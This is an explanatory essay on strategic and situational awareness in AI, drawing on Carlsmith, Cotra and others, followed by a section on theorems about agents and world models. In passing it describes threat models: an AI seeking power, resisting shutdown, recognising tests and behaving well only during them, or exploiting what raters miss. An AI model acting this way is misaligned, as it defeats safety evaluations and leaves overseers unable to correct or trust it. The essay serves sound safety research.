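# Why capable AI would need to model itself, its overseers and its situation

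## What strategic awareness and situational awareness mean

In AI safety research, a system has strategic awareness if it plans with a reasonably accurate picture of the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the environment. It has situational awareness if it knows that it is an AI model, knows how people train and use it, and can use that knowledge. Many arguments about the risks of advanced AI assume that capable systems will have both. Some researchers expect systems to gain this knowledge as they become more competent, because so much practical work depends on it. Others doubt this, or hope to build useful systems that lack it.

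A small office task helps clarify the terms. Marta, a manager, asks the AI assistant in her company's software to move Thursday's budget meeting to a day when everyone can come. To do this well, the assistant has to read several calendars, guess which appointments people would give up, write to the attendees and book a room.

### How a language model is made and used

Most assistants of this kind run on a language model, a large neural network that produces text piece by piece. Developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word in very large amounts of human writing. It picks up a great deal about calendars and managers along the way, and also about language models, since the text includes research papers and code on that subject. In post-training, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant by showing it examples of good answers and adjusting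 it towards answers that earn a high reward. In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a scoring system trained on people's judgements. Many copies of the trained model may run at the same time. The company that offers the assistant places a system prompt before Marta's first message, perhaps giving the assistant's name, the date and some rules about whom it may contact. The company also connects tools, which are programs the model can operate by writing out a command, such as one that reads a calendar or sends an invitation. Separating training from use is a simplification, since in practice developers can go on training a model while people use it. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) openly make the same simplification in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*.

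The assistant's overseers are the people and systems that instruct, evaluate or correct it, or can shut it down. They include Marta and the company's IT administrator, as well as the developer's staff and the automated scorer from post-training.

### Strategic awareness

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defines strategic awareness for systems that already do agentic planning. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. His example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. A world model is whatever lets the planner predict the results of an action in a given state. A planner is strategically aware if the models it plans with are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining and maintaining different forms of power over humans and the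 real-world environment. Power here means roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal, such as money, computing capacity, access and influence.

Carlsmith's rough test for strategic awareness is to ask a system what would follow if it had more computing power, and what would follow if it tried to keep people from switching it off. A strategically aware system could answer both questions roughly as well as a human could, and it would use the models behind those answers to make its plans. Carlsmith thinks it is close enough if people can predict the system's behaviour by assuming it has such models, whatever goes on inside it. He also treats strategic awareness as a matter of degree.

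His negative examples are helpful because both systems plan. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans by looking ahead through possible moves, but it models only the Go board. It doesn't represent the fact that more computing power would improve its play. Self-driving cars, as Carlsmith understood them in 2021, combined route-finding on a fairly limited map with short-range predictions of what other road users would do. He thought neither part was broad enough to handle his two questions, though he added that he had not looked into it.

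Knowledge that a system never uses in planning does not count as strategic awareness either. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, could continue a document that began by announcing an excellent business plan, and the result might contain shrewd remarks about market power. But a system that writes a plan because the text calls for one is not using that plan to choose its own actions. Carlsmith therefore does not call any GPT-3-like system strategically aware, however good its models of the world, unless it uses them to plan.

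Marta's assistant would show strategic awareness if, while working out how to move the meeting, it could predict the effects of having permission to edit everyone's calendar. The permission would make this job and later ones easier, but it would take away some of her colleagues' control over their own time, and the administrator might withdraw the assistant if her colleagues complained. The term covers only the ability to foresee such effects, so an assistant with strategic awareness might never ask for the permission.

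### Situational awareness

For situational awareness, Ngo and colleagues cite Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), an essay about how training on human feedback might lead to an AI takeover. Cotra uses the term for a cluster of skills that let a system refer to itself and make predictions about itself as distinct from the rest of the world. Such a system also understands the outside forces that shaped it, its position relative to actors who may have power over it, and how its actions affect those actors. Some of these skills overlap with strategic awareness.

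Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, wrote a tighter definition that they could test. Under it, a model must know how models like itself are trained, tested and deployed, in about as much technical detail as a human machine-learning engineer. It must recognise which of these stages it is currently in, wherever they differ enough for anyone to tell. It must also know these things as facts about itself. A meeting assistant could do its job while falling some way short of this definition, since Marta gains little if her assistant can explain how developers tune a reward signal.

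Owain Evans, a co-author of that paper, gives a looser definition in the interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. He describes it as knowledge of one's own identity and immediate environment, and the ability to use both to act rationally. In his example, GPT-4 running inside ChatGPT would know that it is GPT-4 and that it is in a web app talking to a user in real time, and would do its tasks better as a result. *Me, Myself, and AI* (Laine et al., 2024), which Evans also worked on, turns the idea into a set of tests. Some check whether a model can recognise text it wrote or predict its own behaviour. In another, the prompt contains one instruction for humans and a different one for AIs, such as to answer in German, and the model has to follow the one that applies to it. Evans reported that many models found this surprisingly hard, although they only needed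 to know that they were AIs.

A system can therefore know that it is a language model and still not plan with that knowledge. Suppose Marta asks her assistant what it is, and it correctly replies that it is a language model that does nothing between conversations unless another program starts it. She then asks it to move a meeting, and it writes to the attendees promising to check in with each of them on Monday. Nothing will start it on Monday, so it has made a plan without using what it just told her. Under Evans's definition, the assistant has the required knowledge but fails to use it. Under Carlsmith's, it would fall short even if it had planned correctly around Monday, unless it had also considered what it could do with more access or a longer run.

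A planner could also, at least in principle, have strategic awareness without much situational awareness. It might understand that having more computing power and not being switched off would serve almost any objective it could have, without knowing which company built it or whether it is currently in training. It would still need to know that people run it and can stop it, so the two properties are hard to separate completely.

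Writers use these terms differently. In his later report *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith counts an understanding of the basic nature of the objective world as part of situational awareness, alongside the model's understanding that it is in a training process and what that process will reward. *The Reasoning Trap* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) divides situational awareness into five levels and calls the fourth "strategic awareness", meaning reasoning about how the system's outputs will affect its own future existence, modification or deployment. Carlsmith's definition of strategic awareness is broader, since it covers power over anything, and he does not define it as a level of situational awareness.

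### What the knowledge is about

A system's knowledge can be about itself, its overseers or the wider world. A system's self-model is the part of its world model that represents the system, and it can be useful without much technical detail. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a benchmark that borrows tests from cognitive science, notes that people do not have to know how many bones they have but should know that they cannot fly to Mars. Similarly, Marta's assistant has to know that it cannot telephone anyone, but it can manage without knowing the size of its network.

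Knowledge about overseers includes what Marta will approve of and what will annoy her. Ngo and colleagues list this first among the things a highly aware system would know, followed by the fact that it is a machine-learning system running on physical hardware, which interface it is using, and how people might deploy other copies of it. Knowledge about the wider world covers everything else, from time zones to the habits of finance departments.

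A second distinction applies to all of these objects. General information is true regardless of who reads it, such as how developers train language models or how managers usually feel about moved meetings. Self-locating information identifies which thing in the world a system is, including its name, its developer, the date and its current stage of use. Berglund and colleagues explain the difference with a story from analytic philosophy. Brad Pitt wakes up with total amnesia and reads a newspaper article about the actor Brad Pitt, which mentions that Pitt must take a daily medicine for a severe health problem. He now knows this fact but doesn't act on it until he thinks that this Brad Pitt might be him. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a paper that is critical of much research on AI deception, draws a similar line between third-party and first-party understanding. A model may know how researchers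 evaluate language models in general, but behaving differently because it thinks it is being evaluated now is a further step.

For the rescheduling task the two distinctions combine as follows.

| Knowledge about | General information | Self-locating information |
|---|---|---|
| The system | Assistants built on language models often mishandle time zones | This assistant is built on a language model and can read calendars but not email |
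| Its overseers | Managers dislike finding out late that a client call has moved | The person giving instructions is Marta, and the administrator reviews the assistant's log |
| The wider world | Finance teams are busy at the end of a quarter | Today is Tuesday and the quarter ends on Friday |

An assistant might have seen the warning about time zones many times during pretraining and be able to repeat it on request. But it has a reason to check the Madrid office's calendar twice only when it connects the warning to itself. The company could make that connection for it with a line in the system prompt, but this would be a much smaller achievement for the model than working it out.

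### From video-game characters to law firms

Cotra arranges cases along a spectrum of situational awareness. At the low end are simple programs that control background characters in video games, which give no sign of representing a world outside the game. GPT-3 comes next. With the right prompt, it would output text saying it was a language model from OpenAI, but it could not consistently predict text describing its own architecture, dataset and training, and Cotra concluded that it had little situational awareness. Laboratory mice plausibly have a fairly stable sense of self and may broadly understand that humans control their bodies and surroundings, though they have no notion of science or of what the experiment is for. Dogs deliberately communicate with their trainers and seem to appreciate that stealing food is safer when nobody is looking. Schoolchildren draw similar but subtler inferences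 about their teachers.

Cotra ranks mice above GPT-3, although GPT-3 could produce far more true sentences about AI than any mouse could. Her ranking seems to depend more on how consistently each one relies on what it knows about its position than on how many facts it knows. She ranks schoolchildren below a literature student who knows how the professor's politics affect grading and a junior lawyer who knows that drinking habits at office happy hours affect promotion. She expected a system able to do frontier science by itself to rank higher still.

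If Marta's assistant understood its situation only as well as a dog does, it would know that she objects to double bookings when she sees them. If it understood as much as the junior lawyer, it would also know that the people who rate its work read its summaries and seldom open the calendar, and it could predict which mistakes they would miss.

None of this implies anything about experience. Mice and dogs may well feel something, but Cotra's comparison concerns only what they can work out about their position. Ngo and colleagues state that situational awareness can be tested through behaviour and should not be confused with awareness in the philosophical or psychological sense. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), a survey of work on whether language models could be conscious, expects that a conscious model would understand and exploit aspects of its situation, but that is no reason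 to call a model conscious because it does so.

Strategic awareness matters because arguments that an AI would seek power depend on the AI being able to see what power would do for it. Carlsmith claims that suitably strategic agents would by default have reason to gain and keep power, since power helps with almost any objective. AlphaGo aims to win at Go and would win more often with more processors, but it will never try to acquire them because its plans contain only moves on a board. A system that does not seek power can still do harm, but Carlsmith argues that the power it already has limits that harm and that it will not resist when people step in to stop it. Situational awareness could also make safety tests misleading. Berglund and colleagues warn that a model with bad aims could recognise a test, behave well during it, and behave differently once people rely on it. Both arguments also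 require the system to have objectives that conflict with what its overseers want, and a system can fully understand its position without having such objectives.

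## The argument that competent AI will come to understand its situation

Carlsmith and Cotra have argued that AI systems will come to understand their situation as they become competent, unless developers work to prevent it. Carlsmith gives his reasons in the incentives section of his 2021 report, and Cotra makes her case through a story about an imaginary model called Alex.

1. People want AI systems to do tasks in the real world, and the real world contains the system itself and its overseers.
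2. Doing these tasks well depends on facts about the system, its overseers and the wider world.
3. Training strengthens whatever improves performance, so it strengthens a grasp of these facts.
4. The system can learn the facts from many sources, including its training text, its tasks and people's feedback on its work.
5. The system will therefore come to understand its situation by default, and a developer who withholds the facts will end up with a less capable system.

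To move the budget meeting, Marta's assistant has to know which calendars it can read, how much notice Marta likes to give and when the quarter ends. A version that kept better track of these things would make fewer mistakes and score higher, so training would favour it even if nobody set out to teach the assistant about itself. Carlsmith and Cotra argue from examples that training is likely to produce this kind of understanding, while other researchers have tried to prove related claims about idealised agents.

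### What real-world work demands

Carlsmith starts with agentic planning, which he thinks is often necessary or very helpful for getting things done, especially in an unfamiliar setting that allows little trial and error. Running experiments and selling products call for planning, as do many of their subtasks, such as gathering information or dividing up a budget. Even a system that only answers questions could benefit from planning, because it must decide which data to look at and which lines of reasoning to follow.

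He sees strategic awareness as close to a basic capacity to "understand what is going on", deal with other agents and recognise the available ways to reach an objective. He concludes that the work people want from AI probably contains many "strategically-aware agentic planning shaped holes". Leaving those holes unfilled would reduce the risk from power-seeking systems but greatly narrow what AI can do.

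In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith illustrates this argument with a robot butler. The butler has to know where its body is to avoid knocking over the plants, what time it is to schedule appointments, and what its abilities are to judge which chores it can take on. Carlsmith thinks the default way to build such a butler would give it roughly as much situational awareness as a human butler has.

Carlsmith did not expect the first advanced systems to look like this, so he next considers one without a body. He imagines an effective personal assistant that works on the user's computer, like the one the company Adept was trying to build. It doesn't need to keep track of the plants, but it still needs to know the time, which user it is working for and what its actions are affecting. To answer emails and arrange events, it needs a good deal of context about the user's life. If it also has live internet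 access, it can read about the company that created it and how that company trains its models. Carlsmith thinks it would be hard to keep such information from an assistant like this.

The two examples support different parts of the argument. The butler needs everyday facts about itself, such as its location and abilities, but it can do its chores without knowing what a reward signal is. The computer assistant may well learn how its developer trains it because it has a browser, but it doesn't need to know this to answer emails. The argument that AI will acquire everyday self-knowledge therefore rests mostly on how useful that knowledge is, while the argument that it will learn about its training and evaluation, which worries safety researchers most, rests more on how easily it could come across that information.

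Carlsmith also concedes that some valuable work may not need situational awareness. His main example is coding. A sorting function can be correct whether or not its author knew the date. He thinks patching security vulnerabilities and parts of alignment research, such as helping people interpret models' internals, might be similar. He therefore calls avoiding situational awareness an important path to explore, though he does not want to rely on it.

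Carlsmith's 2021 report lists several reasons why an automated economy might do without strategically aware planners. Translating languages and classifying proteins didn't seem to require them, at least at the level AI had then reached. Specialised systems might have less need for a broad view, much as a factory worker can do one job well without knowing the company's strategy. Developers might also avoid such planners because of the risks, or because the systems might deserve moral concern. He expected any strategically aware planners to work alongside many systems that were not, and thought it possible that they would never be very important.

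### How training could supply the knowledge

In Cotra's scenario, an imaginary company called Magma trains Alex to predict text and video, then to imitate what people do at a computer. Magma then uses reinforcement learning on a wide range of difficult tasks, with people judging much of the work. Cotra assumes this works well enough that Alex can advance frontier science by itself, then asks what Alex would know about its own position.

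She thinks Alex would get evidence about its situation from several sources. Human feedback would carry information about what raters look for, what they fail to understand and which biases they have. The raters would probably also teach Alex directly that it is a machine-learning model, since they want an assistant that understands its role. Magma would want Alex to automate AI research, which is lucrative. That work involves designing models much like Alex, writing the automated signals that reward them and building the web pages that human raters use. Alex could also read about machine learning, including descriptions of its own design.

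Cotra describes this information as redundantly encoded, meaning the same facts appear in many forms, so a model that misses one clue has others. She thinks Alex would find the fact that it is a machine-learning model about as obvious as the fact that dropped objects fall, and details about its training and its trainers' psychology only somewhat less obvious.

In the talk *“Situational Awareness” Makes Measuring Safety Tricky* (2023), Cotra explains why training would lead a model to use evidence about its situation. Developers train a model by adjusting it to reduce its loss, a number that measures its errors. A model that understands how people train and use it can predict some things better, so Cotra says there is a loss gradient toward situational awareness. This means that small improvements in the model's understanding bring small reductions in error, which training can build on. She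 also expects developers to reward such knowledge as part of making a model helpful. For example, they want a model that finished training in 2022 to say that it doesn't know about 2023 rather than invent events.

Carlsmith's 2021 report gives two more reasons why a system might gain this knowledge even when its task doesn't require it. First, most useful tasks may have little training data of their own, so the most efficient way to automate them may be to train a general planner with a broad picture of the world and then adapt it to each task. Carlsmith credits this point to Richard Ngo, the lead author of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. Second, training on large amounts of internet text seems a poor way to limit what a system understands about its strategic situation.

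Carlsmith's other reason is that awareness could be a byproduct of sophistication. A system trained only to predict text might develop planning and a broad model of the world because they help it predict, and its designers might not be able to tell. A system might also infer strategically important facts from information that seemed harmless to the people who supplied it. Carlsmith thinks such byproducts are more likely if planning and broad world models are very useful, because training would then tend to produce them whether or not anyone wanted them.

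He counts all of this as an incentive to build strategically aware planners. In his example of how he uses the word, if people pay well for tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones. Still, he puts the most weight on the direct usefulness of these systems, and he would be substantially comforted if they had no special advantage for the tasks people want done.

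A model could have evidence about its situation without forming a self-model from it. Carlsmith grants in *Scheming AIs* that ordinary text prediction may not push a model to form much of a self-concept. Post-training teaches a model to say that it is GPT-4 and that OpenAI trained it, but the model might learn this only as the right response to a certain kind of question. Cotra saw signs of such shallowness in 2023. Models could write coherent code, but they often made mistakes when asked for code that would call the model itself through OpenAI's programming interface.

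She compared this with arithmetic. Small language models had memorised that 2 + 2 = 4 but couldn't carry the tens, while larger ones seemed to use something closer to a general method. She expected situational awareness to develop similarly, with no sharp line between having it and lacking it. Carlsmith is wary of dismissing a model's statements about itself as memorised. He thinks that if a model uses the fact that it is GPT-4 as smoothly and consistently as something that understood that fact would, people should assume by default that the model has something like understanding.

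The argument also depends on how the model is trained. If developers train a model only on self-contained puzzles, knowledge about real users will not raise its score, even if that knowledge might be useful later. Carlsmith replies that developers who want good personal assistants will probably include realistic users and live websites in training. He also assumes that they will keep training models on their interactions with real users. Under those conditions, a model's knowledge of its situation could repeatedly help it score higher.

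### What withholding the knowledge would cost

Cotra believes that even if a developer hid the most obvious evidence, a system as intelligent as Alex would still have many less obvious clues, and that censoring everything it could use would dramatically reduce its economic value. Magma could remove every document that mentions Alex, but Alex would still work with people, receive their feedback and do research on models like itself. Preventing that too would mean giving up much of the work Magma built Alex to do.

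In her talk, Cotra gives a smaller example, in which a developer wants a system to believe that it is 2023 and that it is still in training, when it is actually 2025 and people use it everywhere. By then the system has earned money and changed the world, and its inputs will tend to reflect this. The developer could keep those inputs to short, plain text with few clues. But Cotra expected developers to give their systems more and more information, because better-informed systems are usually more valuable.

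Cotra doesn't estimate the loss in value, and her conclusion depends heavily on assuming that Alex can do frontier science alone. A weaker system would draw fewer inferences from the same clues, so hiding things from it would sacrifice less value. Carlsmith likewise says that the more sophisticated a system is, the harder it is to stop it from inferring hidden information. Cotra also assumes that Magma is racing to build the most powerful model it can and taking only basic safety precautions, so nobody in her scenario tries serious censorship.

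Hiding only the specific details of an AI's situation from it might not be enough for safety either. Carlsmith points out that a system with goals of its own could reason that, whoever it is and whatever the date, it will probably do better by performing well in training now and gaining power later.

### Necessary, helpful or hard to avoid

The claim that competent AI will be situationally aware might mean that tasks require this awareness, that it makes a system better at them, or that it develops whether or not it helps. Each version needs its own evidence.

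A single system that does a task without situational awareness refutes the claim that the task requires it. Carlsmith warns that predictions of this kind have a poor track record, and accepts that the evidence from GPT-4 could count against his view. If GPT-4 lacked situational awareness, then it performed many sophisticated tasks without it, and more advanced versions might do the same with harder ones.

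The five-step argument doesn't need such a strong claim, because training can strengthen knowledge that helps only a little. If knowing the date prevented one scheduling mistake in fifty, a developer who wanted the best assistant would still want the model to use the date. Developers could test whether a fact helps by withholding it from one version of a system and comparing the results with those of a version that has it. But even if the fact helps, the model may not have to learn it in training. Marta's company can put the date in the system prompt and leave it out for work that doesn't need it.

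If situational awareness is hard to avoid, it should appear in models even when nobody tries to produce it. Some evidence for this comes from evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI write that models appear to become more situationally aware as they become more capable. Players of tabletop games metagame when they choose a move using knowledge from outside the game. OpenAI uses the word for models that reason about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario in front of them.

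That pattern fits the argument, but capability could be rising together with other things that increase awareness. Newer models have also been trained on more recent text about AI and gone through different post-training. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research tentatively said that evaluation awareness in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 came mostly from the fine-tuning meant to align the model with its developer's aims, while in an earlier experimental model it seemed to result more from reinforcement learning for capabilities. He suggested that the two might be different forms of awareness. If he is right, some of the awareness comes from efforts to make a model behave well, and a developer could not avoid it simply by training less for competence.

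If a task required situational awareness, a developer would have to accept it or give up on the task. If awareness only helps, the developer can do without it and accept somewhat worse performance. If models pick it up regardless, a developer who wanted to avoid it would have to look for it and remove it, even where it brought no benefit.

### From knowing the job to knowing what power would bring

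Even if the argument shows that Marta's assistant understands its tools, its overseers and its place in the company, it doesn't show that the assistant understands what power would bring. The assistant might still be unable to answer Carlsmith's two test questions, about having more computing power and resisting being switched off, because moving a meeting gives it little reason to consider them.

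Some jobs require an AI to understand power. Carlsmith mentions business, military and political strategy, where people will want AI systems that can recognise and use the available levers of power. An AI that plans a supermarket chain's expansion has to predict how rivals, suppliers and regulators will react. It then has a working model of what gaining power does, though the power belongs to the chain. To apply this model to itself, the AI would have to notice that it is also an actor with resources that people can increase or take away. That is a fairly short step if the budget it is planning includes its own computing costs.

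Security work involves similar knowledge. A defender has to understand how intruders gain and keep control of computers, including how they get into a network, widen their permissions and keep their access after someone notices them. Carlsmith's concession about patching vulnerabilities seems right for a flaw in a single file, since a model can fix the code without knowing who runs it. But to guard a live network for a month, a system would have to distinguish its own activity from an intruder's, keep track of its own permissions and consider attempts to switch it off, since disabling it is an obvious way to begin an attack.

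Of the work an AI might do, AI research probably leads most directly to an understanding of its own situation. Researchers routinely ask what a model could do with more computing power, and those who study oversight ask how a model might avoid correction. These are general versions of Carlsmith's two test questions, and to apply them to itself the system only has to recognise that it is a model of the kind it studies. Cotra thinks a capable researcher would see this easily. Carlsmith's view that some alignment research might not need situational awareness is compatible with hers, because he has in mind separate tasks that people could hand over, whereas she describes a system that automates the whole process, from the chips to the reward signals.

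In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith lists conditions that an AI would have to meet before it sought power in the way that worries him. One is that it considers a plan that involves taking power against its overseers' wishes. He treats strategic and situational awareness as requirements for this, but notes that a system could have both and still never consider such a plan.

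The length of a task also matters. An AI that has to finish a coding task in ten minutes may gain nothing from hacking into extra computers, even if it knows how useful they would be. Carlsmith thinks many of the tasks people want AI to do are too short to reward large-scale power-seeking, though helping a company grow over five years or managing someone's retirement savings might take long enough.

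### Whether Carlsmith and Cotra have changed their minds

Cotra's early warnings have become much more widely accepted. In an October 2025 interview with her for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, the host Rob Wiblin recalled their conversation two and a half years earlier about models' growing situational awareness and the deception it could make possible. He said the topic was now completely mainstream and listed it among the issues she had recognised before most others.

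In 2021 Carlsmith thought that existing AI systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. By 2025 he thought that AI agents already met many of his conditions concerning planning and motivation. He still thought that effective planners with better-than-human abilities would by default understand how to gain power and the benefits of having it.

He did revise his account of what an AI would do with this understanding, writing that some of his earlier work had been too vague about why power-seeking would be rational for an AI. In the 2025 essay he considers how likely the AI is to succeed, how bad failure would be for it, how much it objects to the steps involved, and how satisfied it would be without taking power. An AI could therefore understand what power would bring and still have good reason not to seek it. He also thought people could probably get a lot of useful intellectual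 work from AI systems that lack the relevant kinds of strategic and situational awareness.

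## What mathematical results say about agents and models of their world

Several researchers have tried to prove that anything that controls its surroundings well enough must contain a model of them. The oldest of these proofs shows much less than its title suggests. The recent ones support the claim better, but they apply to idealised agents, and the model they guarantee is of the agent's surroundings, not of the agent itself.

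### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, who worked in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, published "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". A regulator is anything that steers an outcome, such as a thermostat. In their set-up, a system is in some state, the regulator responds, and the state and the response together determine the outcome. A regulator is best if it gives the outcome the lowest possible entropy, which means making it as predictable as possible.

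Suppose that on cold days a heating controller sometimes picks a setting that leads to 21 degrees and sometimes one that leads to 18. It could make the temperature more predictable by always picking the setting whose result is already more common overall. So in any given state, the best possible regulator never alternates between responses that lead to different outcomes. It might still alternate between responses that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby regard this as needless complexity. A regulator without it always gives the same response to the same state, and they count any such fixed rule as a model of the system.

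Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that Conant and Ashby's paper on the theorem might have the most misleading title and summary he had ever seen on a mathematics paper. The proof assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, so it has nothing to work out. The theorem also counts trivial regulators as models, such as one that merely repeats the system's state, or a heater in a well-insulated storeroom that stays on one setting whatever the weather.

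Wentworth then looked for conditions under which a regulator would have to build a model. In his version, the regulator sees one batch of information, stores some of it, and then receives a second batch that determines which problem it has to solve. For example, Marta's assistant might read everyone's calendar on Monday, keep only short notes, and find out on Tuesday which of many possible requests Marta has. If the range of requests is wide enough, any difference in what the calendars imply will matter to some request, so the notes have to preserve it. If the notes must also be as short as possible, they should contain nothing else. Wentworth proves that the best possible notes are then equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the system's state, given the first batch of information. His regulator has to decide optimally with the smallest possible memory, which no real system does exactly,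 but the proof shows that the pressure to build a model comes from the variety of problems the regulator might face.

A later version of the good regulator theorem drops the requirement of optimality. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) set out to accommodate the many simple robots from artificial life research that do their tasks with no apparent model. They call a regulator good if it can keep itself and its environment within some set of acceptable conditions indefinitely. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as its sensors receive new input. The observer lists the combinations of regulator state and environment state that can continue indefinitely without leaving the acceptable set. The environment states paired with a given regulator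 state are the ones the regulator "believes" possible when it is in that state.

These beliefs can be trivial. A doorstop does its job with only one state, so the belief an observer attributes to it never changes. The beliefs attributed to a detective who rules out suspects one after another would change as the case progressed. Virgo and colleagues hold that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the regulator, and that a different observer could attribute a different one. Their theorem covers both a thermostat that regulates a room and an animal that regulates its own body temperature, but in each case the attributed model is of the environment. The theorem therefore does not imply a self-model, even for a system whose whole task is to look after itself.

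### Agents that can pursue many goals

The result that bears most directly on AI agents comes from *General agents contain world models*, by Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025). They concluded that an agent could not become generally capable without learning how its world works. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had suggested that it could, arguing that intelligence needs no internal representation.

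An environment is defined by its states, the available actions and, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. Let P stand for one of these probabilities, such as the chance that the Madrid office accepts when Marta's assistant sends it an invitation. There are finitely many states and at least two actions, and the probabilities stay the same over time. The agent can always see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. The agent is a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action, always the same one for the same inputs.

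The simplest goals are to bring about a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence of n such goals, which the agent has to achieve in order, has depth n. A goal can also offer alternatives, so a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer. The failure rate δ is relative to the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 90% as often as the best possible agent on every goal up to depth n. For a goal that the best agent would achieve 80% of the time, that means succeeding at least 72% of the time.

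Theorem 1 states that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can estimate every P in the environment, with an error that satisfies

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The limit on the error shrinks as the goals get longer and as the agent fails less often, so long goals can make up for frequent failure. Even if an agent does only a tenth as well as the best possible one, its choices are enough to estimate a P of 0.5 to within 0.05, as long as it does this well on all goals up to depth 2,001.

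The proof gives the agent goals that it can meet in either of two ways, much as you can learn what someone thinks of a coin from the bets they take. Suppose Marta's assistant can meet its goal by first booking the small room, then sending the Madrid office 100 invitations on separate occasions and getting at most 30 acceptances. It can also meet the goal by first booking the large room, then sending the same invitations and getting more than 30. Once it has booked a room, it can do nothing to change Madrid's answers, so it does best by choosing the more likely alternative at the start, and its first booking shows which one that is.

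An experimenter can then repeat the question with 31 acceptances, 32 and so on. If Madrid accepts half the time, a perfect agent books the large room until the number reaches 50, then switches to the small one. The switching point divided by 100 is the estimate of P. Each invitation adds two steps to the goal, one for getting into position and sending it and one for getting the specified reply. The first booking adds one more, so 100 invitations make a goal of depth 201.

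This procedure doesn't require looking inside the agent. It works on every agent that meets the assumptions, however its developers built or trained it, so the information must already be present in the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues suggest that overseers could use it for safety, by extracting a capable agent's knowledge of the world and checking plans against it. This would be laborious at any realistic scale, since even a toy environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 probabilities to estimate.

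### How much the agent has to know

With δ = 0.1 and n = 201, the estimate for an event with P = 0.5 is within about 0.053 of the truth, so between roughly 45% and 55%. The possible error shrinks for less likely events, but more slowly than the probability.

| True probability P | Largest error, n = 201 | Largest error, n = 2,001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.017 |
| 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.0105 | 0.0033 |
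| 0.001 | 0.0033 | 0.0011 |

At P = 0.01 and n = 201, the bound allows an error as large as the probability itself, so an agent could satisfy it while treating a one-in-a-hundred event as something that never happens. More generally, Richens and colleagues note that an agent that sometimes fails, or that can only handle goals of limited length, need not have learned about sufficiently unlikely outcomes.

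The formula is loose when δ is small because it has to hold for every failure rate. Analysing the bets directly gives a tighter answer. With P = 0.5 and a threshold of 49 or 50 acceptances, the worse alternative is only about 85% as likely to succeed as the better one, so an agent with δ = 0.1 cannot choose it and has to switch at exactly 50. An event with a 1% chance has about a 63% chance of happening at least once in 100 attempts, so this agent cannot bet against it either. It can treat an event as impossible only if the event's chance is below about 0.7%. A perfect agent would have nearly the same cutoff, because an event with a 0.5% chance probably won't happen in 100 attempts and betting against it is correct. Allowing 1,000 attempts lowers the cutoff to about a tenth of that level.

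Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes don't need a world model, though they could still have one. Theorem 2 concerns an agent that is optimal at bringing about a chosen result at the very next step but may fail at any longer task. It has to pick the action most likely to work, but it doesn't need to know how likely that is. If an email gets an answer 90% of the time and a phone message 80%, the agent sends the email, and it would do the same if the figures were 9% and 8%. Richens and colleagues prove that its choices can't be used to put any limits on the probabilities, since all the actions might work equally well, in which case any choice would be optimal.

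### Random choices, hidden facts and memory

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent acts deterministically and can observe the full state of its environment. Neither assumption fits today's AI agents well. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and Marta's assistant cannot see whether her colleagues have read its messages. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, restates the original bound unchanged and then removes both assumptions.

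If the agent can act at random, δ has to be below one half. An agent that has to do only half as well as the best possible agent can toss a fair coin at every either-or goal, and its choices then reveal nothing about what it knows. The bound also becomes looser, rising in the worked example from about 0.053 to 0.079 for P = 0.5, and from about 0.0105 to 0.028 for P = 0.01.

The theorem also holds when the agent sees only part of the environment, or even when every state looks the same to it. This is possible because the goals refer to the actual state of the environment, such as whether a colleague has read a message, and have no deadline. An agent can choose the likelier alternative at the start and then act at random until it happens to have made enough attempts. It uses its knowledge only in that first choice, and it may achieve the goal without ever finding out. Cifuentes notes that the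 result might fail if slow success counted for less. It would also fail if the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, because the agent would then not need to know the hidden probabilities. Goals about the actual state are plausible, since Marta wants people to turn up whether or not the assistant hears about it.

Cifuentes also reduces how general the agent has to be. In the original proof, the goal "at most 30 acceptances" includes every order in which those acceptances could arrive, which is an enormous number of alternatives. Agents that don't act at random only need to do well on goals with two alternatives, such as getting one acceptance or a long run of refusals.

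The result also assumes that the agent does reasonably well on every goal up to depth n, so the bound is useless if the agent always fails at even one of them. Richens and colleagues tested their method without this assumption in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, and every agent failed completely at some goals. The method still worked on average. With goals up to depth 50, the mean error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. However, these agents planned with an explicit model learned from the data. The experiment shows that an outsider can recover a model from an agent's choices, but it doesn't test whether an agent built without an explicit model would develop a model of its environment.

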